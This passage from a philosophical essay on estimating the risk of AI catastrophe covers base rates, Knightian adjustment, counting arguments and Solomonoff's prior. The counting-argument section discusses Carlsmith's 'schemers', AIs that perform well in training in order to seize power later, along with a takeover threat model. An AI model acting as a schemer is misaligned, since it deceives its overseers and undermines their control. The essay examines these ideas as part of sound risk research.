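Alexander then tries several ways of arguing from uncertainty to safety. One appeals to the base rate for inventions. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. He answers that a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human ancestor about a dozen times, and that each time the successor wiped out its predecessor, so by that comparison the rate is near 100 percent. How far the successors were to blame is open to dispute. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, and he finds none in Cowen's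 post.

Another approach is to count scenarios and give each the same weight. The aliens may be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they may only want uranium. If "they kill everyone" is one of a hundred possibilities, its probability is 1 percent, and listing more than two hundred would bring it below half a percent. Alexander objects that the scenarios aren't equally specific or equally likely. One in which the aliens' religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years shouldn't count as much as one in which they want to study us.

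Cowen called this a "gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He complained that Alexander had ignored historical reasoning, competition with China and Knightian uncertainty, to which people can't attach well-founded probabilities, and above all had missed the point that AI is coming anyway. His complaint is partly fair. His original post argues that the world is leaving its long period of stability whatever anyone does, so nobody can choose to preserve it, and he supports work on making AI safe. But that argument is about what to do, and it doesn't change P(C given R). Appealing to Knightian uncertainty alone doesn't change it either, because such uncertainty is a reason to doubt any single number, including a low one.

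Alexander's strongest point is that a low probability needs as much support as a high one. Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, which is Alexander's own estimate for extinction, or 5 percent, or 1 percent, and Cowen doesn't say which. This is a good objection to anyone who sets P(C given R) near zero because the future is unpredictable, but it doesn't show that P(C given R) is high. The starship seems dangerous partly because we know that whoever built it is far more powerful than we are and may not care about us. An unpredictable comet tail would cause less alarm. To justify a substantial P(C given R) for AI in the same way, one would need to argue that the unlisted futures also contain something powerful that people don't control.

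His final claim, that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50 percent, goes too far. It uses the two-cell partition again and conflicts with his own objection to counting scenarios. Suppose someone claims total uncertainty about each of three statements: AI causes extinction, people survive but permanently lose control to AI, and neither happens. Giving each 50 percent would make their credences add up to 150 percent.

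### Adjusting for what the model leaves out

Ngo, who has debated AI risk at length with the pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks much of the disagreement over extreme estimates is miscommunication. Some people report what their model of the world implies, while others first adjust for Knightian uncertainty, by which Ngo means flaws and gaps in the model that they can't account for directly. He calls making this adjustment following Knightian norms. Someone who follows them and can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still report a credence of 10, 20 or 30 percent that they will.

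He thinks people can estimate how much to set aside by looking at the kind of support a model has, such as how long they have thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. Call the amount set aside z. If m is the credence in catastrophe that the model gives, and d is the credence in catastrophe if the model fails, the adjusted figure is

(1 − z) × m + z × d

This has the same form as the split between listed and unlisted futures, with z replacing P(R) and d replacing P(C given R). Suppose an optimist's model gives 0.1 percent and a pessimist's gives 99 percent, and each sets aside 20 percent.

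| Credence in catastrophe if the model fails (d) | Optimist's adjusted figure | Pessimist's adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 18.1% | 97.2% |

The pessimist's estimate falls in every row and stays above 80 percent only if d is at least 4 percent. The optimist's estimate depends almost entirely on d and exceeds 1 percent only if d is above 4.6 percent. Ngo's method for choosing z doesn't give a value for d. He admits that people, himself included, often add all of z to whichever side they think doesn't bear the burden of proof, which he calls unprincipled. If they put the burden on those who predict catastrophe, d is zero, so the adjustment lowers high estimates and never raises low ones. A commenter on Ngo's post argues that doubting a model doesn't protect against a gloomy conclusion unless the prior gives separate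 grounds for reassurance.

Ngo advises talking about the models. Listeners can examine the claim "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive" whatever value of z they favor, whereas "90 percent" can lead to an argument about whether anyone can know such a thing. Reporting separate shares for catastrophe, no catastrophe and Knightian uncertainty would also keep z visible, but it gives up the single number, as imprecise probability does more formally.

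### Counting goals

Some writers on AI risk have tried to make progress by counting the goals an AI might have. If nearly all of those goals would bring it into conflict with people, futures nobody has listed are likely to be dangerous too, and P(C given R) is high even if nobody has described how a catastrophe would happen.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the most careful version of the counting argument. It defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a model that scores well without scheming has to care about gold coins, about the reward itself, or about something that almost always goes along with them. A schemer could care about paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these could give it a reason to collect coins now and seek power afterwards. More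 goals therefore lead to scheming than to good performance without scheming. On the "strict" counting argument, this means we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things equal.

Carlsmith gives little weight to the strict argument, because training might favor one class of models over the other. He gives more weight to a "hazy" argument that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial credence unless we can explain why training would avoid them. He grants that this isn't especially principled. Even if it works, it only supports a credence in scheming, and a schemer might still fail to take control.

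Belrose and Pope object that both versions are indifference reasoning, and that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost all the ways to assign sums to problems that fit the 992 examples get nearly every other problem wrong. If training were equally likely to produce any of these assignments, the network would memorize its examples and get a new problem right once in 19,999 tries, but such networks do learn to add.

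Equal weights over complete assignments make this failure inevitable, because the answers to the examples carry no information about the answers to anything else. Likewise, an analyst who spread her credence evenly over every complete history of the future could not use anything she observed to predict what came next.

Bad networks exist in practice. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and close to chance on new ones. Many lay near the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5 percent of new cases right. So ordinary training is much more likely to reach some solutions than others, and the number of bad ones is a poor guide to which it will reach.

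In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith imagines that a man called Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing of Bob's tastes, Carlsmith would put a high probability on Chinese. He then supposes he learns that Bob went golfing the week before, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led him to expect a cinema, but it isn't clear that he should now think Bob avoided Chinese food. Similarly, learning that networks generalize doesn't obviously make scheming improbable. A network that has only memorized its training examples fails on new problems, whereas a schemer can do well on them because doing well is part of its plan.

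I find nothing in the restaurant case, however, that fixes the size of "hefty".

Equal weights over restaurants give Chinese food a 91 percent chance of being chosen, compared with a third under equal weights over cuisines. Carlsmith says in *Scheming AIs* that when we don't know which cuisine someone prefers, it is tempting to move towards equal weights over cuisines. For AI, this means moving from counting goals towards counting kinds of model, which makes scheming much less dominant.

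Belrose answered that if the principle of indifference is invalid, the counting argument fails, whatever one thinks about the nature of AI goals. This is right about the strict version of the argument. But Belrose and Pope also recommend a credence in spontaneous scheming of perhaps 0.1 percent or less, and refuting an argument for a high credence doesn't justify a low one. To justify it, they need evidence that training disfavors schemers. They briefly offer some, such as that networks tend to learn functions in which small changes to the input produce small changes in the output, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply on subtle cues. Carlsmith thinks such evidence matters more than the merits of counting and could quickly outweigh any prior based on a count. He also asks what Belrose and Pope would use instead of indifference when the detective has to say something about Snodgrass.

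The dispute has since widened from scheming to AI catastrophe in general. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that the case for near-certain doom in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rests on the vast number of possible minds, few of them friendly. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein because almost all possible proteins are useless. Evolution modifies proteins that already work rather than drawing them at random. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 percent alike. Developers likewise start from human data and existing systems. This undermines the argument that doom is nearly certain, but a search that starts near human values could still end somewhere bad, and Gyges accepts that incautious developers could cause a catastrophe.

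A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argues that although we may not know the right way to spread credence over possible goals, almost any way of doing so gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds in a preference for them. The essay's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. Only a minute fraction of the possible sets of DNA for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, the author points out, yet evolution readily produces clever animals with legs because legs are useful. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that similarly favors AIs that leave people alive.

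The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train AI systems. The commenter would rather drop equal weights and give more weight to goals with shorter descriptions, an idea that Solomonoff's universal prior makes exact. The author doubts that any single language is the right one for writing the descriptions.

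## Solomonoff's universal prior

Anyone who weights hypotheses by the length of their descriptions has to choose a language for the descriptions and decide how much each extra symbol reduces a hypothesis's weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed a way to do this for every computable hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that his scheme solves the problem of inferring the unobserved from the observed. If they are right, the scheme should give an analyst values for P(R) and P(C given R), even though R contains futures nobody has described.

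### Weighing programs

Solomonoff treats each computer program as a hypothesis about the whole course of events. The program is written in 0s and 1s, and the computer that reads it prints a record of everything that happens, also in 0s and 1s. No program may be the beginning of another, which makes the set of programs a prefix-free code. Solomonoff gives a program of length L the weight 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each digit.

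In a toy language with only four programs, the record might show whether an AI catastrophe happens in each year.

| Program | Weight | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | No catastrophe, ever |
| 10 | 1/4 | Catastrophe in year 4 |
| 110 | 1/8 | Catastrophe in year 2 |
| 111 | 1/8 | Catastrophe in year 6 |

The weights add up to 1. The code has to be prefix-free because if 1 were also a program, it would add another 1/2 and push the total above 1. Before any evidence, the probability of catastrophe is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, or 50 percent. If three quiet years pass, program 110 is ruled out. The other catastrophic programs have a combined weight of 3/8 out of the remaining 7/8, so the probability falls to 43 percent.

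A real version needs a universal language, in which one can write an interpreter for any other language. It has infinitely many programs, but the calculation has the same form. The probability of a record x is

M(x) = the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all programs whose printed record begins with x

and the probability that y comes next is M(xy) / M(x).

The Kolmogorov complexity, K, of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A thousand 9s in a row have a low K because a short loop prints them, while a thousand random digits have a K of about their own length. Solomonoff's prior, M, also covers hypotheses that involve chance. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that mixing all computable probability distributions, each weighted by 2 to the power −K, gives a result that agrees with M up to a constant factor.

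They also show how the same weights arise from the principle of indifference. If every string of ten binary digits is equally likely, then in the toy language the program 110 gets 1/8, because 128 of the 1,024 strings begin with it, and the program 0 gets 1/2, because 512 do. Equal weights over strings thus produce unequal weights over hypotheses. The language supplies the division into cells that equal weighting left open.

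### What happens to the catch-all

Suppose the analyst has thought of only the first two programs in the toy language. R then consists of 110 and 111, so P(R) is 1/4 and P(C given R) is 1. R also has a likelihood, which the catch-all usually lacks. Half of R's weight is on a program that prints three quiet years, so the probability of three quiet years given R is 1/2. After those years, P(R) falls from 1/4 to 1/7 by Bayes's rule.

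A universal language would fix the same quantities for the real future. Every computable hypothesis has a positive weight even before anyone thinks of it, so no new scenario starts from zero. For this reason, Rathmanner and Hutter consider the problem of new hypotheses formally solved. When someone describes a new hypothesis, the analyst looks up its weight and applies the old evidence to it as if it had been on the list from the start.

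The universal prior also penalizes hypotheses built around what has already happened, the practice that worried de Heide. A program that accounts for a complicated record by storing a copy of it has to be about as long as the record, so it begins with a tiny weight. Rathmanner and Hutter's example is the ancient model of the planets, to which astronomers kept adding circles upon circles to fit their observations until Copernicus proposed a neater one. If a writer worked last year's AI news into a scenario, each arbitrary detail would likewise lower the scenario's starting weight.

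### What the convergence theorem guarantees

If a computable probability distribution generates the observations, then the predictions of Solomonoff's prior M provably converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, as the number of observations grows.

The reason is easiest to see in a deterministic world, where the true program never makes a wrong prediction and so never loses its weight. Whenever the mixture M gives a high probability to something that then fails to happen, the programs that predicted it are eliminated. This can happen only a limited number of times before the true program holds most of the remaining weight. If the true program is K digits long, the probabilities that M gives to wrong next observations add up, over all time, to at most K × 0.69, which is about 14 for a program of 20 digits.

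The theorem requires the world to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think every known physical system meets this condition, while Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls it hard to evaluate. The theorem also sets no deadline for accurate predictions, which is a larger difficulty for estimates of catastrophe. A completely wrong prediction adds only 1 to a total that may reach 14. If the true program prints a million days without catastrophe and then an extinction, M can miss the extinction entirely and still satisfy the bound, though nobody would survive to benefit from its better predictions afterwards.

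The theorem also doesn't support these particular weights. Sterkenburg points out that any mixture converges if it gives some positive weight to every computable distribution. An analyst could divide or multiply the weight of every catastrophic program by a thousand, then rescale, and the guarantee would still hold. The theorem therefore doesn't determine what P(C given R) should be.

### Short phrases and short programs

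Solomonoff's prior penalises the length of programs that print whole histories, not the length of phrases that describe those histories. It therefore need not favour "AI kills everyone" just because the claim is short, as people sometimes infer. In the toy language, the probability of catastrophe is the sum of the weights of the three programs that print histories containing one.

Rathmanner and Hutter call a claim of this sort a partial hypothesis. Their example is "all ravens are black", which covers every complete hypothesis in which no raven has another colour. Its probability is the sum of theirs. Likewise, the probability of "some AI catastrophe happens" is the sum of the probabilities of every complete hypothesis in which one happens. "No AI catastrophe happens" is about as short, and the two can't both be probable, so a short phrase doesn't always describe a probable event. A longer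 phrase can even describe a more probable event, since "a virus or a war kills everyone" is at least as likely as "a virus kills everyone".

A sceptic can make the opposite mistake of concluding that catastrophe is improbable because each detailed route to it requires a long run of particular events. The total risk also depends on how many such routes there are. Suppose the future depends on twenty independent events, each as uncertain as a coin toss. Every possible sequence then has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If 1,000 sequences are catastrophic, the total risk is about 0.1 percent, and if half of all sequences are catastrophic, it is 50 percent.

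The total also depends on how fast the number of catastrophic programs grows with program length. Suppose that, after the analyst discards every program that contradicts the past and rescales the rest, 1,000 catastrophic programs of one length have a weight of 2⁻²⁰ each, or about 0.1 percent together. A program one digit longer weighs half as much. If the number of catastrophic programs doubles with each digit, every longer length also contributes about 0.1 percent, and eleven lengths take the total past 1 percent. If the number grows by only half with each digit, each contribution is three quarters of the previous one and the total stays below 0.4 percent. The growth rate depends on the language, but nobody knows how to count the catastrophic programs to find it.

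Yudkowsky's *Privileging the Hypothesis* is about singling out one possibility without evidence. In its example, a detective in a town of a million people suggests that Snodgrass committed a murder. Yudkowsky argues that the detective should have evidence pointing to Snodgrass before even raising his name. He measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds of a hypothesis, and most of the bits are needed to find the few candidates worth considering. If a diamond lies in one of a billion boxes, it takes about 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes and only another 4 to have better than even odds of choosing the right one.

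An analyst who gives 5 percent to one intricate story about a rogue AI because she can't rule it out makes the same mistake as the detective does with Snodgrass. That criticism doesn't apply to AI catastrophe as a whole, which is more like the claim that the murderer is left-handed. That claim has a probability of perhaps 10 percent, even though no evidence points to any particular left-hander, because it covers about 100,000 people.

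Yudkowsky also describes a misuse of doubt in which a creationist points to a dispute among biologists about how evolution works and concludes that God may have designed living things, even though the dispute is only between naturalistic theories. Treating doubt about the listed AI scenarios as direct support for extinction, or for a happy ending, would be the same mistake.

### The choice of language

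Everything so far assumes a language, and a program that is short in one may be long in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Suppose someone can write an interpreter for language 2 in language 1, and that it is c digits long. Any program in language 2 then becomes a program in language 1 if one puts the interpreter in front of it, so for every x

K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

The same holds in the other direction, with a different constant. Neither constant depends on x, so the difference per digit approaches zero as the record gets longer.

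The constant can still make an enormous difference to the weight of a single hypothesis, though. Each binary digit can change the weight by a factor of two, so ten digits can change it by a factor of about 1,000. An interpreter of only 125 characters, at eight digits a character, has 1,000 digits, so the theorem would allow a weight to differ between languages by a factor of about 10^301. Sterkenburg adds that, for a given sequence, one can choose languages that make the gap as large as one likes.

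To see what this does to an estimate of risk, suppose the hypotheses that fit the past fall into two clusters. Those in the high-risk cluster give AI catastrophe a probability of 0.9, and those in the low-risk cluster give it 0.01. With an advantage of 10 bits, the high-risk cluster has odds of 1,024 to 1, so

P(C) = (1,024/1,025) × 0.9 + (1/1,025) × 0.01 = 0.899

If the low-risk cluster has the 10-bit advantage, P(C) is 0.011.

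| Advantage | P(C) if the high-risk cluster has it | P(C) if the low-risk cluster has it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 1 bit | 60.3% | 30.7% |
| 3 bits | 80.1% | 10.9% |
| 5 bits | 87.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 bits | 89.9% | 1.1% |

Moving from one end of the last row to the other requires a 20-bit swing. Because each cluster's weight can change, the theorem allows that swing if the two interpreters have a combined length of at least 20 digits, as any real pair will.

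In this example, the estimate stays at or above 1 percent in every language, but only because even the reassuring hypotheses imply a risk of 1 percent. If they implied 0.01 percent, a 10-bit advantage for them would lower P(C) to about 0.1 percent. So a sceptic who wants a negligible estimate needs simple hypotheses that imply a negligible risk, and whether they are simple depends on the language.

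Rathmanner and Hutter reply that extreme cases come from rigged languages. One could define a language in which a long, patternless string counts as a single symbol, but no reasonable person would use it. They propose allowing only "natural" languages, which have short interpreters between them. They admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that choosing the most natural language as the standard for the others would be circular. Their proposal excludes absurd languages, but a ten-bit difference may be enough to sustain a dispute about AI risk, and two sensible languages can differ by that much.

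### Whether evidence can correct the choice

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that in the case of AI catastrophe, accumulating evidence won't make up for a badly chosen language. The author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure based on the available evidence. The risk of extinction by asteroid is canonical even without a precedent, because astronomers keep measuring orbits and their measurements bear directly on the chance of an impact.

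For AI, the author treats each framework as a programming language. In a language built around Yudkowsky's concepts, an AI that deceives its makers and takes over is a short program. The other language takes its concepts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In that language, the short program is perhaps a world whose institutions adapt to AI. The author uses the two men as illustrations and doesn't suggest that either reasons this way. Which cluster is simple depends on the language chosen.

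The argument then depends on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one cluster divided by its probability under the other. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. If both clusters predict the history of AI so far equally well, the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay roughly where the choice of language set them. The author calls this evidential screening and claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would not remove the influence of the priors. With the numbers in the last row of the table, the two analysts would still differ by 89 percentage points.

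For a few quiet years, a ratio near 1 is about right. Suppose the high-risk cluster's 90 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a constant yearly risk of about 3 percent over the rest of the century. The chance of ten quiet years is then 73 percent under that cluster and almost 100 percent under the low-risk cluster, so ten quiet years would move the odds by less than half a bit. A thousand quiet years at the same yearly risk would move the odds by about 45 bits, more than enough to reverse a 10-bit advantage. The screening would last that long only if the date of the catastrophe kept moving later under the high-risk hypotheses.

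Besides quiet years, the evidence also includes how AI systems behave in tests, whether safety training works and how companies respond to accidents. Suppose a certain kind of finding has a probability of 60 percent under the high-risk cluster and 50 percent under the low-risk one. A single observation barely shifts the odds between the clusters, but if the high-risk cluster is right, about 345 independent ones will shift them by 10 bits on average. If the probabilities are 80 and 50 percent, 36 are enough. The LessWrong post defines screening so that the main hypotheses must agree, but it gives no measurements showing that they do agree about AI.

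One can always construct two hypotheses that agree about everything up to now. For example, one can take any good model of the world and add an instruction that ends the world in 2060. No evidence before 2060 can distinguish the two versions, so their relative credence until then depends on the prior. But the same construction works for asteroids, with an instruction that changes gravity in 2060, and the author accepts that asteroid risk is canonical. To show that AI is different, the author needs rival hypotheses that agree about present systems, disagree about much more capable ones and don't look contrived. Such hypotheses may well exist, and if they hold most of the credence, the screening argument is right about them.

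The author makes a further argument about evidence that isn't neutral. Suppose a new model finds many unknown security flaws in software. Under one framework, this is a sign that AI is outrunning human control, and the risk estimate goes up, while under the other it is a warning that prompts regulation, and the estimate goes down. If enough evidence is like this, the gap between the two estimates changes at random instead of closing.

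This can happen, but not when likelihood ratios are near 1, because evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't change anyone's odds. The two arguments therefore can't both apply to the same evidence. The post's appendix also notes that likelihood ratios between given models don't depend on the language. Two analysts who compare the same pair of fully specified hypotheses must multiply their odds by the same number, so the gap between their log odds, measured in bits, stays constant. They can move in opposite directions only if they mean different mixtures of hypotheses by "high risk".

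Permanent disagreement requires even more. According to a footnote in the post, it arises when people give zero probability to each other's central mechanisms. Ideal users of Solomonoff's prior never give zero probability to a computable mechanism. Each of them is certain, before seeing any evidence, that their predictions will converge, but the practical worry is that this may not happen in time.

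### Defining the catastrophe

The LessWrong post identifies a second source of arbitrariness in the word "permanent". A future counts as a permanent loss of control only if it contains a moment after which people never recover control. No finite simulation can confirm this, because recovery might come one step later. A program that sorts simulated futures into catastrophic and safe has to stop at some point and decide. The author proves that every such program will misclassify some futures, and concludes that analysts with different frameworks will measure different events.

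The proof does limited damage because it guarantees only a minimum weight for the misjudged futures, and that minimum halves with every digit added to the sorting program. For a program of a few hundred digits, the minimum is far too small to matter, though the actual error could be much larger. Analysts can also avoid the problem by estimating the probability of something they can check by a date, such as human extinction by 2100 or a loss of control that has lasted fifty years. They would then have to say how closely this outcome corresponds to the permanent loss they care about.

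### Agreed precursors

As a remedy, the author proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before the catastrophe, and on whether it would raise or lower their estimates. The example for AI is a system that illegally acquires $100 million of computing resources on its own initiative. If the camps agree only that the event is a necessary step, it will produce another dispute.

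Suppose both camps accept that such an event has a 50 percent chance of happening within five years under the high-risk cluster and 5 percent under the low-risk one. If it happens, both multiply their odds on the high-risk cluster by ten. The analyst who began at 1.1 percent had odds of 1,024 to 1 against that cluster, so she moves only to 1.9 percent. After three independent precursors of the same strength, she is at 45 percent. Her opponent stays at about 90 percent, so the gap between them has halved.

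The absence of a precursor is weaker evidence than its presence. Its absence has a probability of 50 percent under the high-risk cluster and 95 percent under the low-risk one, so it only cuts the odds of the high-risk cluster by about half. If none of the three events happens, the alarmed analyst's estimate falls from 89.9 to 89.4 percent. Watching for precursors of this kind would therefore persuade a mistaken sceptic much sooner than a mistaken pessimist. To persuade the pessimist, both sides would need to find events that are nearly certain under the high-risk cluster, so that their absence would be strong evidence against it.

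### What a computer can calculate

Nobody can follow Solomonoff's rule exactly, even after choosing a language, because no algorithm computes M. Adding up the programs that print a given record x requires knowing which programs will ever print it, and a program that has printed nothing for a year may start tomorrow. As a computer runs more programs for longer, its running total for M(x) rises towards the true value.

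Predictions are harder to approximate because each one divides one such total by another, and Sterkenburg shows that the quotient needn't approach its limit from one side. More computing may therefore make the estimate less accurate, and the analyst can't tell how far off it is. An estimate of P(C) that has settled at 2 percent could jump when the computer finds one more short program.

A computable substitute can't keep the guarantee of convergence either, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963. For any computable method that predicts the next digit, an algorithm can generate a sequence by running the method and always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is therefore computable, but the method never learns to predict it. Every method that anyone could use thus fails on some computable pattern.

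Solomonoff's prior seemed to remove the catch-all, R, by giving weight to every computable hypothesis, but any usable approximation has to neglect some of them, which brings R back. An analyst who uses an approximation must again ask how likely it is that the truth lies among the neglected hypotheses and how many of those are catastrophic, and she can't get either answer from the approximation.

Sven Neth, whose dilemma Sterkenburg reports, shows that the usual defences of the prior conflict. Defenders answer the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary by saying that all versions of the prior converge in the long run. They also say that computers can approximate the prior, even though nobody can compute it. But two computable approximations need not converge, because each may rule out a pattern that the other allows, so defenders who turn to approximations can no longer appeal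 to convergence. For AI risk, this means that two analysts with different approximations could go on disagreeing about P(C) however much evidence they shared.

Rathmanner and Hutter defend the prior as a gold standard, an ideal to aim at but not reach. They compare it to perfect chess, which would require searching every possible game to its end. No computer can do that, but programs that search part of the way beat world champions. Rathmanner and Hutter see little practical difference between a calculation that would outlast the universe and one that is impossible in principle. They also point to successful approximations of the prior, including one that efficiently mixes a huge class of simple predictive models and compresses data well.

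Chess programs, however, play millions of games, so their programmers can see which shortcuts win. Forecasters of human extinction have no such record to learn from. Sterkenburg objects more generally that, for any computable method, someone can choose a language and a limit on computing time under which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior. The advice to approximate the prior then amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice needs the mathematics.

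Rathmanner and Hutter's best reply on the choice of language is to put everything people already know, including all of science, before the observations the analyst wants to extend. The record is then so long that the choice of language should hardly affect the prediction of what comes next. This is persuasive for the next sunrise or chemical reaction, where past observations rule out most of the alternatives, but least persuasive for hypotheses that agree on that whole record and differ only over AI systems that nobody has built.

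## Inferring unconceived risks from past failures to conceive them

An analyst who can't compute a prior for the catch-all can still ask how often people in her position have missed something important. The philosopher Kyle Stanford asked this about scientists and concluded that they have repeatedly overlooked serious possibilities in virtually every field. If people who list hazards do no better, that record is a reason to set P(R) high.

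### Stanford's argument

Stanford challenges inference by elimination, in which a scientist considers several explanations, finds evidence against all but one and believes the one that is left. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, illustrates it with a murder in a secluded manor. If one of five suspects must have done it and the evidence clears four, the fifth is guilty. This works because everyone knows who was in the house, whereas scientists have no complete list of the possible theories of heredity or matter.

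As Magnus reconstructs it, the argument starts from the historical claim that past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to the successful theories they favoured. Present scientists are therefore probably failing in the same way, so we shouldn't believe today's best theories insofar as the case for them rests on ruling out alternatives.

An overlooked idea counts only if the evidence of the day supported it about as well as it supported the theory scientists accepted, and if the idea was a serious proposal, which for Stanford means that scientists later accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from mechanics. While Aristotle's account of motion was dominant, the available evidence also supported the later accounts of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had thought of yet.

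The pessimistic induction is an older argument that present theories are probably false because past ones were. Defenders of science can answer that present theories are far more precise and powerful. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, thinks this answer is much less convincing when the induction is about scientists' ability to conceive of alternatives, because today's scientists are hardly more imaginative than the best of their predecessors. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report Juha Saatsi's objection that this new induction still relies on the old one. The new induction is nevertheless useful to a hazard analyst, because she wants to know how good people are at thinking of possibilities, and she couldn't learn that from a list of false theories.

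*Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Stanford, 2006) examines Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that the parts of the body shed minute granules, or "gemmules", which carry characteristics to the next generation (Cambridge University Library, *The genesis of pangenesis*). On this theory, a parent's nose helps produce the child's nose. Darwin did not consider that some hereditary material might produce both noses, without the parent's nose causing the child's.

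His successors missed other possibilities, which Ruhmkorff (2011) summarizes in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Francis Galton assumed that each unit of hereditary material expresses itself automatically and grows into the organ it encodes, overlooking the possibility that its expression depends on other units. August Weismann never conceived of a specialized cell that keeps a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information.

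### What this does to the catch-all

Ruhmkorff's later paper, *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, works out what Stanford's conclusion would mean for someone who assigns probabilities. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best one on the list, the catch-all should have at least about as much credence as that best theory. Call their starting credences c and b. Once the evidence has eliminated every other theory on the list,

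P(best theory) = b / (b + c)

which can't be much more than one half. Suppose the best theory starts at 0.3, two rivals at 0.2 each and the catch-all at 0.3. Refuting both rivals takes the best theory only to 50 percent. If the catch-all had started at 0.03 and the best theory at 0.57, the same refutations would have taken it to 95 percent.

The catch-all also does not shrink as people discover what was in it. Finding one overlooked theory is no reason to think there are no others, and Ruhmkorff suggests that it may even be a reason to raise the catch-all, because it adds another case to the record of things people had missed. This casts some doubt on the practice of subtracting a new scenario's credence from R. When someone describes gradual disempowerment, the analyst might reasonably move two points from R to the list and then restore R to its previous size.

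### How far the pattern extends

Ruhmkorff doesn't think Stanford has shown that unconceived alternatives probably exist. He argues that even if people are bad at noticing tigers, it doesn't follow that there are always tigers to notice. Stanford's historical sample can't settle the matter, because he draws it from theories that science has since replaced. Darwin, Galton and Weismann also worked on the same phenomena in succession, so at most one of their theories could have survived. If only a few plausible theories of heredity exist, each failure removes one of them and makes the current theory more likely to be right.

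Ruhmkorff also objects that nobody can tell where the argument applies. Stanford exempts cases like the manor and confines his doubts to subjects in which we have good reason to think we can't list all the plausible possibilities. But if people are as bad at judging this as he claims, they can't rely on their sense of which subjects those are. History is uncertain evidence too, because it isn't clear whether nineteenth-century failures in the study of heredity should make anyone doubt modern genetics, which is a very different science.

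Magnus is more favourable to the argument, but accepts only a "retail" version, which raises doubts about a particular theory when scientists reached it by elimination and had no good reason to think they had considered every serious rival. He rejects the "wholesale" version, which would cast doubt on all of science. In 1785, for example, no observation could have distinguished special relativity from the older physics, because everything anyone had measured moved too slowly. Yet a physicist of the time would have had no more reason to take relativity seriously than we have to believe we live in a computer simulation. Magnus concludes that the two theories were not equally well confirmed, even though relativity was later accepted.

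He does offer a reason, independent of the historical cases, to expect omissions. Scientists make progress by working within a shared framework without questioning all of it at once, so they will rarely survey every alternative. But he doubts that case studies will ever yield a rate, such as "90 percent of lists were incomplete", because the cases are too different to form a single class.

The scope objection is less of a problem for the AI risk analyst than for Stanford, because she already doubts that her list is complete. Magnus's doubt about rates is a bigger problem for her, because she needs a value for P(R), and "people often miss things" is compatible with both 0.2 and 0.9.

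Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith also object that a large, well-connected community may think of things that no individual in it would. Stanford replies that modern scientific communities are more prone to overlooking alternatives than earlier ones were. Darwin was a gentleman amateur who could follow his curiosity, whereas professionals depend on their colleagues for jobs and on peer review for grants. In an experiment Stanford cites, reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, though the evidence was equally strong. People who write AI scenarios face fewer gatekeepers, since anyone can post one online, but they may still share blind spots if they all read the same posts.

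### When finding nothing is evidence

If people have searched hard for alternatives and found none, that should count for something. Particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism for decades before any experiment could test it, partly because they knew of no other way to account for their data. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that such reasoning can be sound. They call a theory empirically adequate if it is consistent with all past and future observations, and they treat the number of alternatives to it as an unknown quantity. Their proof needs five assumptions:

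- Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning that scientists have found none doesn't change our credence that the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of finding alternatives is independent of how many there are.
- A failed search doesn't become more likely as the number of alternatives grows, or less likely as the problem gets harder.
- The theory doesn't become more likely to be adequate as the number of alternatives grows.
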